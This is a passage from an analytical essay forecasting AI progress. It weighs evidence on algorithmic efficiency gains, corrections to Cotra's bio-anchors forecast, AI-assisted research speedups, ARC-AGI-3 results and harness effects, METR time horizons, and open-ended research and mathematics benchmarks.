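This equals about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. The 352 is the least certain number because it comes from extrapolating a trend in very small networks across several orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the designs' scaling exponents by 25% either way.

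If compute stopped growing, improvements of this kind would stop becoming more valuable, and new ones would be harder to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 1e15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 1e25 FLOP. A researcher who could run only the small test might discard it.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed budget of 1e16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, or 1.35x a year. Progress could slow to roughly that rate. However, 1e16 FLOP is tiny compared with a modern training run, and larger budgets may leave more room for improvement.

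Progress might also hold up better than this history suggests. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed budget, they would have more reason to look for methods that use compute more efficiently, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has seen the leading companies work under such a limit, so we can't tell how much they would improve their methods.

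### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's forecast depends heavily on how fast she assumes algorithms will improve. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes her admitting that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She started from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but did not yet have a transformative model to improve. Such a model might also require progress on several problems, such as vision, language and movement.

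She therefore assumed that compute requirements would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She also limited the total gain to a factor of 100 for the two lowest anchors and up to 100,000 for the highest.

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's version of the model with newer data from Epoch. He found that effective compute had grown about 10.7x a year, because physical compute grew 3.6x and algorithms improved 3x. Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6x a year in total. At the faster rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in just under three years instead of more than five.

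They predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but they left out the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. With algorithms supplying 1.3x of the 3.6x growth they expected, physical compute would have had to grow about 2.8x. On a logarithmic scale, their low estimate of algorithmic progress explains about three quarters of the difference between 3.6x and 10.7x.

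Faster growth in compute and algorithms brings the date in Davidson's model forward from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change, to about 2030, comes from Crox's assumption that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. That assumption reduced the compute required for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, and it is much harder to check against data than the growth rates.

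Alexander thinks Cotra's rate was too low because she took it from an easy task. By 2019, researchers had found most of the ways to match AlexNet with less compute, but they still had plenty to discover at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. Their rate for a small, fixed amount of compute, 1.35x a year, is very close to Cotra's, so she may have been about right for constant compute but wrong for compute that grew several-fold every year.

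### Adding algorithms to the chips of 2030

Epoch considers a training run of 2e29 FLOP feasible in 2030, ten years after the baseline for Cotra's anchors. If algorithms improve 3x a year over that time, the run is equivalent in 2020 terms to:

2e29 × 3^10 ≈ 2e29 × 59,000 ≈ 1.2e34 FLOP

That is four times the median of her genome anchor and 40% of the median for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon, the anchor she considered most likely. If the chip supply allowed a run of 9e29 FLOP, Epoch's median projection, that run would be equivalent to about 5e34 FLOP and would exceed the medium-horizon median too.

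Other rates give very different results for the 2e29 FLOP run.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over ten years | Equivalent in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Highest anchor median passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 14 | 3e30 | Lifetime (1e28) |
| 2.1x | 1,700 | 3e32 | Short horizon (1e31) |
| 3x | 59,000 | 1.2e34 | Genome (3e33) |
| 6x | 60 million | 1.2e37 | Medium horizon (3e34) |
| 10x | 10 billion | 2e39 | Long horizon (1e38) |

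Uncertainty about algorithms matters far more than uncertainty about chips. The results for 2.1x and 6x rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about 36,000, while the top of Epoch's range for the physical size of the run is only 50 times the bottom. The 16x catch-up rate, which would put the run past even the evolution anchor, doesn't apply here because the developer of a leading model has no stronger model to copy.

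An estimate of 3x a year may be too high, because the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found, the switch to Transformers, came before Cotra's 2020 baseline. Cotra also limited total gains, to a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. Progress of 3x a year would reach that limit in a little over six years. With the limit, the requirement could never fall below 3e31 physical FLOP, 150 times the size of the 2030 run. These limits were her own judgements, though, and she had studied the subject little.

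The 3x rate could also be too low, because most measurements of pretraining leave out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run. I think 3x is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence doesn't rule out 2x or 6x.

### Can AI-run research speed up progress?

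If AI systems could do more of the research, algorithms might improve faster without more chips. Developers already report large gains from using them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared the model's research decisions with those of human researchers, the model's were better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

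Most of these figures measure effort or opinion rather than better algorithms. Engineers can merge more code without making a better discovery, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Some outside evidence does suggest a real change in programming. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

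Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help would make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. A better model makes research more productive, the research produces better algorithms, and those algorithms produce a still better model. Progress accelerates if each round of this loop brings a larger gain than the last:

(algorithmic gain from more research) × (research gain from a better model) × (model gain from better algorithms) > 1

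They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They set the last term to 6.5, the number of points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute (about 15 points for a tenfold increase). The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

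Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, when tools of this kind had no clear benefit. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point. At that rate, a gain of one point leads to a further gain of about 0.6, then 0.3, shrinking towards zero. These further gains are probably smaller still, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high and labour is only part of what research needs.

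The 9% is an average, though, and they believe the benefit per point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the benefit would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If the gain was only twofold and also came from those eight points, the benefit would be 9% per point. The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If that rate is 10x a year instead of 3x and their other numbers are unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. So their calculation is only weak evidence that AI research is not already accelerating itself.

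Faster progress would not settle the question either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar model to show that more staff and compute can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone notices it, because improvements take time to reach the next generation of models. It may later end as the remaining discoveries become harder.

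The main dispute is whether research can speed up without more compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments and other development work. Even a huge number of AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips, unless they could learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and compute to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

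How companies divide their spending gives a rough idea of how much extra research labour would help without more compute. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies spend efficiently, that share implies that 1% more research labour raises research effort by about a third of 1%. If the share stayed constant, ten times as much research labour with the same compute would multiply research effort by only about 2.2. The gain would be smaller if compute became a tighter limit as labour grew.

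Gundlach and colleagues' findings make this limit more serious, since researchers may need large experiments to recognise the most valuable ideas. AI agents doing research also appear to run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

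AI systems may also improve some kinds of algorithm much faster than others. An agent can check immediately whether a program runs faster, but testing a new network design takes longer and costs more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress will probably speed up temporarily, then slow down when the parts that AI can't improve become the limit. They also consider it plausible that AI would become very good at optimising algorithms before it could make the breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new situations.

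## Do the abilities said to be missing arrive?

More compute and better algorithms won't be enough if present methods lack an ability that human-level work requires. Critics have named several such abilities, and researchers now have test results for four of them: solving new kinds of problem, finishing long tasks, learning on the job and doing open-ended research.

### New kinds of problem

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than having many skills already. He created the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule, such as completing a pattern or letting objects fall, changes from task to task, so memorised answers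 don't help.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a version 1 task and about five minutes on a version 2 task, which combines several rules. Version 3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

| Version | Launch | Earlier scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
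| 1 | 2019 | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 75–88% (o3-preview, late 2024); 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| 2 | March 2025 | 24% (competition winner, 2025); 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| 3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (all leading models at launch) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol); 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

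The competition winners worked under tight limits on compute, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. Costs have also fallen quickly. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that o3-preview scored 75% on version 1 at $200 per task, and that about a year later Gemini 3 Pro got the same score at 49 cents per task.

Scores on version 3 measure how efficiently a player learns as well as whether it wins. For each level, the score is:

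(human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. Only moves count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Most people would score much less than 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

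### Why Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different "harnesses", the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it grows too long.

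OpenAI had already complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official setup threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

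TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. But I think the higher score is more relevant for estimating what Astra can do, since a human player also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to software built for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use, such as those behind the higher score.

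### Has the ability arrived?

Chollet has moved towards the optimists. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". When version 3 came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that, after Astra's result, he said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward.

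Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize disagrees. It calls Astra a step change, but ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which real work often lacks.

The main reason for doubt is that developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened with versions 1 and 2, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the colour code of ARC tasks (3 for green, 6 for magenta), which the foundation had not given it. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the correct solutions, so that the private tasks are no longer very new to it.

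A model can score highly on version 1 of ARC-AGI without anything like general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public tasks. Training and testing it took a little over four hours on one H100. The network can do nothing else, and it scored only about 17% on version 2.

There is some evidence of the same problem with version 3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did very well on games with common mechanics but worse than the older model on games that combined rules in less familiar ways. These results don't show what Anthropic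 trained on, and they aren't evidence about Astra.

Scores have fallen with each new version of ARC-AGI. Models that did well on version 2 scored under 1% on version 3, partly because of the harness, and then took about five months to master it. This is strong evidence that developers can quickly teach their models a new kind of puzzle once they have seen it. The first scores on a fourth version would be better evidence of whether models can handle a new kind of puzzle at first sight than further gains on version 3 would be.

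ARC-AGI results suggest that pretraining alone is not enough. The foundation reported in 2026 that models without reasoning at run time still did poorly on version 1, seven years after its launch. The later gains came from systems that combined several methods, so they support the broader claim that developers' current methods, taken together, could reach human level.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

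LeCun argues that language models can't be reliable over long answers because each step brings another chance of going wrong. If the chance of an error at each step is e, the chance that an answer of n steps is entirely correct is:

(1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula holds only if errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. The last condition matters most. If a model notices and fixes 99 of every 100 errors it makes, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and it gets 90% of the 1,000-step answers right. People also make frequent mistakes, and they finish long projects by checking their work.

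Even if the formula is right, it gives a reason to keep scaling. If a model's error rate per step is e, the length of task it completes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score only from 99% to 99.9%, which is easy to mistake for diminishing returns.

Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and test how errors build up in practice. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to look up a few words at each turn and keep a running total of their numbers. The models didn't have to plan or know anything, so any failure was in carrying out the steps.

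Larger models kept going for many more turns than small ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy fell as the task went on, and the longer text explained only part of the fall. When the researchers filled the record of earlier turns with wrong answers, the models made more mistakes afterwards. In this respect the models did worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the formula treats errors as independent. Letting the models reason before answering fixed this problem, but making them larger did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

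### What METR's time horizons show

Keeping a running total is an artificial task, whereas METR's time horizons are based on more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve shows 50% success, or 80% for a stricter version.

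If we treat each minute of human work as one step, we can use LeCun's formula to convert each 50% horizon into an error rate. Of the first four horizons below, GPT-4's is from Epoch AI's list and the other three are from the estimates METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Implied errors per minute of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
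| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | 0.07% or less |

LeCun's argument works only if the error rate e stays roughly fixed as models improve, but on these tasks the implied rate fell at least 250-fold in three years.

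The 80% horizon can be used to test the formula. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes and its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. If the error rate were constant, a model that completes 80% of 27-minute tasks would complete 50% of tasks that take about 84 minutes and only 9% of tasks that take nearly five hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half of the tasks that long.

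One explanation is that the model corrects many of its errors when it has time to. Another is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. If some five-hour tasks are easy for the model and some ten-minute tasks are nearly impossible, the curve will be flat even if errors compound within each task. Either way, we can't predict performance on long tasks by multiplying the error rate on short ones.

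The same figures support a weaker version of LeCun's complaint. A model that can succeed four times out of five only on tasks shorter than half an hour isn't ready to work unsupervised in most skilled jobs, however long its 50% horizon is.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because the test has too few tasks that long. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling choice that had raised recent estimates by up to a quarter, and in June it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. No METR horizon for Astra had been found by October. The trend up to early 2026 is therefore much better established than anything since, and it covers only software tasks whose results can be scored.

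### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known statement of this problem in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had tried using language models for routine work on his podcast and found that they were often good at first but never improved. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each plays a few notes and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. People are useful at work largely because they learn from their mistakes and pick up how things are done. Patel guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by about 2032.

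Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agreed in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He said you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember, and put AGI about a decade away. He also thinks reinforcement learning is a wasteful way to learn. If the final answer is right, training makes every step towards it more likely, including the mistaken ones, whereas a person would think about which steps had worked.

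Critics complain that models need too much experience to learn and don't keep what they have learned. Results on ARC-AGI-3 bear on the first complaint. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models, because it thought models would need far more exploration even in the games they solved.

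So a leading model can now learn a small, unfamiliar world from less experience than a person needs. The model had already trained on trillions of tokens, though people also bring years of experience of how objects behave. Karpathy's complaint is that training itself is inefficient, and this result doesn't show otherwise.

It is even weaker evidence about memory. Astra kept everything it learned about a game in its context, as notes, saved reasoning and summaries, and its parameters didn't change. The gap between its two scores shows how much its performance depends on that record. Most of the games also take people at most about 20 minutes, while learning a job takes months, and over that time the summaries would have to leave out nearly everything. No test discussed here measures a model over months in one job.

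Researchers have methods for changing a model's parameters as it works. The breakthrough in the 2024 ARC competition was "test-time training", in which a model briefly trains on the few examples in a task before answering it. This method scored 53.5% on the private version 1 tasks. ARC Prize also gave an award to CompressARC, a system that trains from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data, and solves 20–34% of version 1. These results show that networks can learn something from very few examples, but the puzzles are tiny and separate, and neither system has to remember one while it learns the next.

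Amodei's answer, that a long context can do most of what people mean by learning on the job, looks more plausible after Astra than it did in February. If he is right, current approaches already have the ability they need and must extend it from minutes to months. Otherwise, they will need a way to keep updating a model after release without damaging what it has already learned.

### Open-ended research

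Most tests of AI research give the model a fixed goal, such as making a program run faster. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a researcher's job. They took the central questions of two good unpublished papers, so that no model could have read the answers. For each question, they gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute, then asked the researchers who wrote the papers to judge the results.

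The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. The original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were judging a machine's attempt at their own work, which could have made them harsher. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, the pattern agrees with METR's finding that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. It counts against the claim that mid-2026 approaches could replace a researcher, although it doesn't show whether they could with more compute.

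In mathematics, by contrast, the best model in July 2025 solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI maintains, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 98% for Astra. A computer can check the answers, so there is little doubt about the score. But other people chose the problems and the answers were already known, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose its own problems or solve open ones.

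New theorems would be better evidence, but the ones claimed so far have been checked to different degrees. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s, but its post mentions no outside verification. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A proof checked this way is about as certain as mathematics gets, provided someone confirms that the formal statement matches the theorem the paper claims to prove. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and at the time of writing mathematicians had had only about a day to read the manuscripts.

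*ARC-AGI-3* proposes a rule that fits this contrast, which is that models can automate a field when their training covers enough of its knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. In the research that Kirgis and colleagues tested, an agent had no way to find out during the six days that it was pursuing the wrong idea. If the rule holds, more compute won't be enough, and progress will also depend on how much skilled work developers can turn into tasks with checkable answers.

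### What produced the gains?

OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The published tests allow a rough estimate.

The software around the models had a large effect on their ARC-AGI-3 scores, raising Astra's by 37 points and nearly tripling Sol's. It can't fully explain Astra's lead over Sol, because Astra led by 55 points when both used the Standard harness. With reasoning retained and summaries turned on, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones.

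Longer reasoning at run time seems to have mattered less than one might expect. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting and 62.7% at maximum effort. Perhaps much of the reasoning in the Standard runs repeated work the model had already done.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what Astra can do when it must answer at once, without writing out steps. Astra's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that such horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes at the end of the decade. They warn that their estimate for Astra is rough because it had nearly mastered their tasks.

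Since the model wrote nothing down, this gain must come from training. Larger or better pretraining is a likely cause, which would fit the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026. But reinforcement learning also changes the parameters, and a model may learn to do in one step what it used to write out. The result is some evidence that more pretraining can still improve models, but it doesn't show that pretraining alone would be enough.

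Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the growth in METR's horizons, since work is easiest to check in software. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, predicts that the pace will drop back in 2026 or 2027 because scaling up reinforcement learning will start to require large amounts of compute, as Ord also argues. METR's recent measurements are too uncertain to show whether the slowdown has begun.

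Marcus sees a different cause, Astra's use of symbols. Astra wrote its notes on the games in a compact algebra of its own, which recorded where objects were and what each control did. In a separate test where it could run code, it built map readers, planners and search programs for each game. Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this vindication of his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world, but adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is. However, the trained network produced the symbols when they were useful, without anyone having to build them in, which is hard to reconcile with the view that deep learning can't reach human-level AI without a different design.
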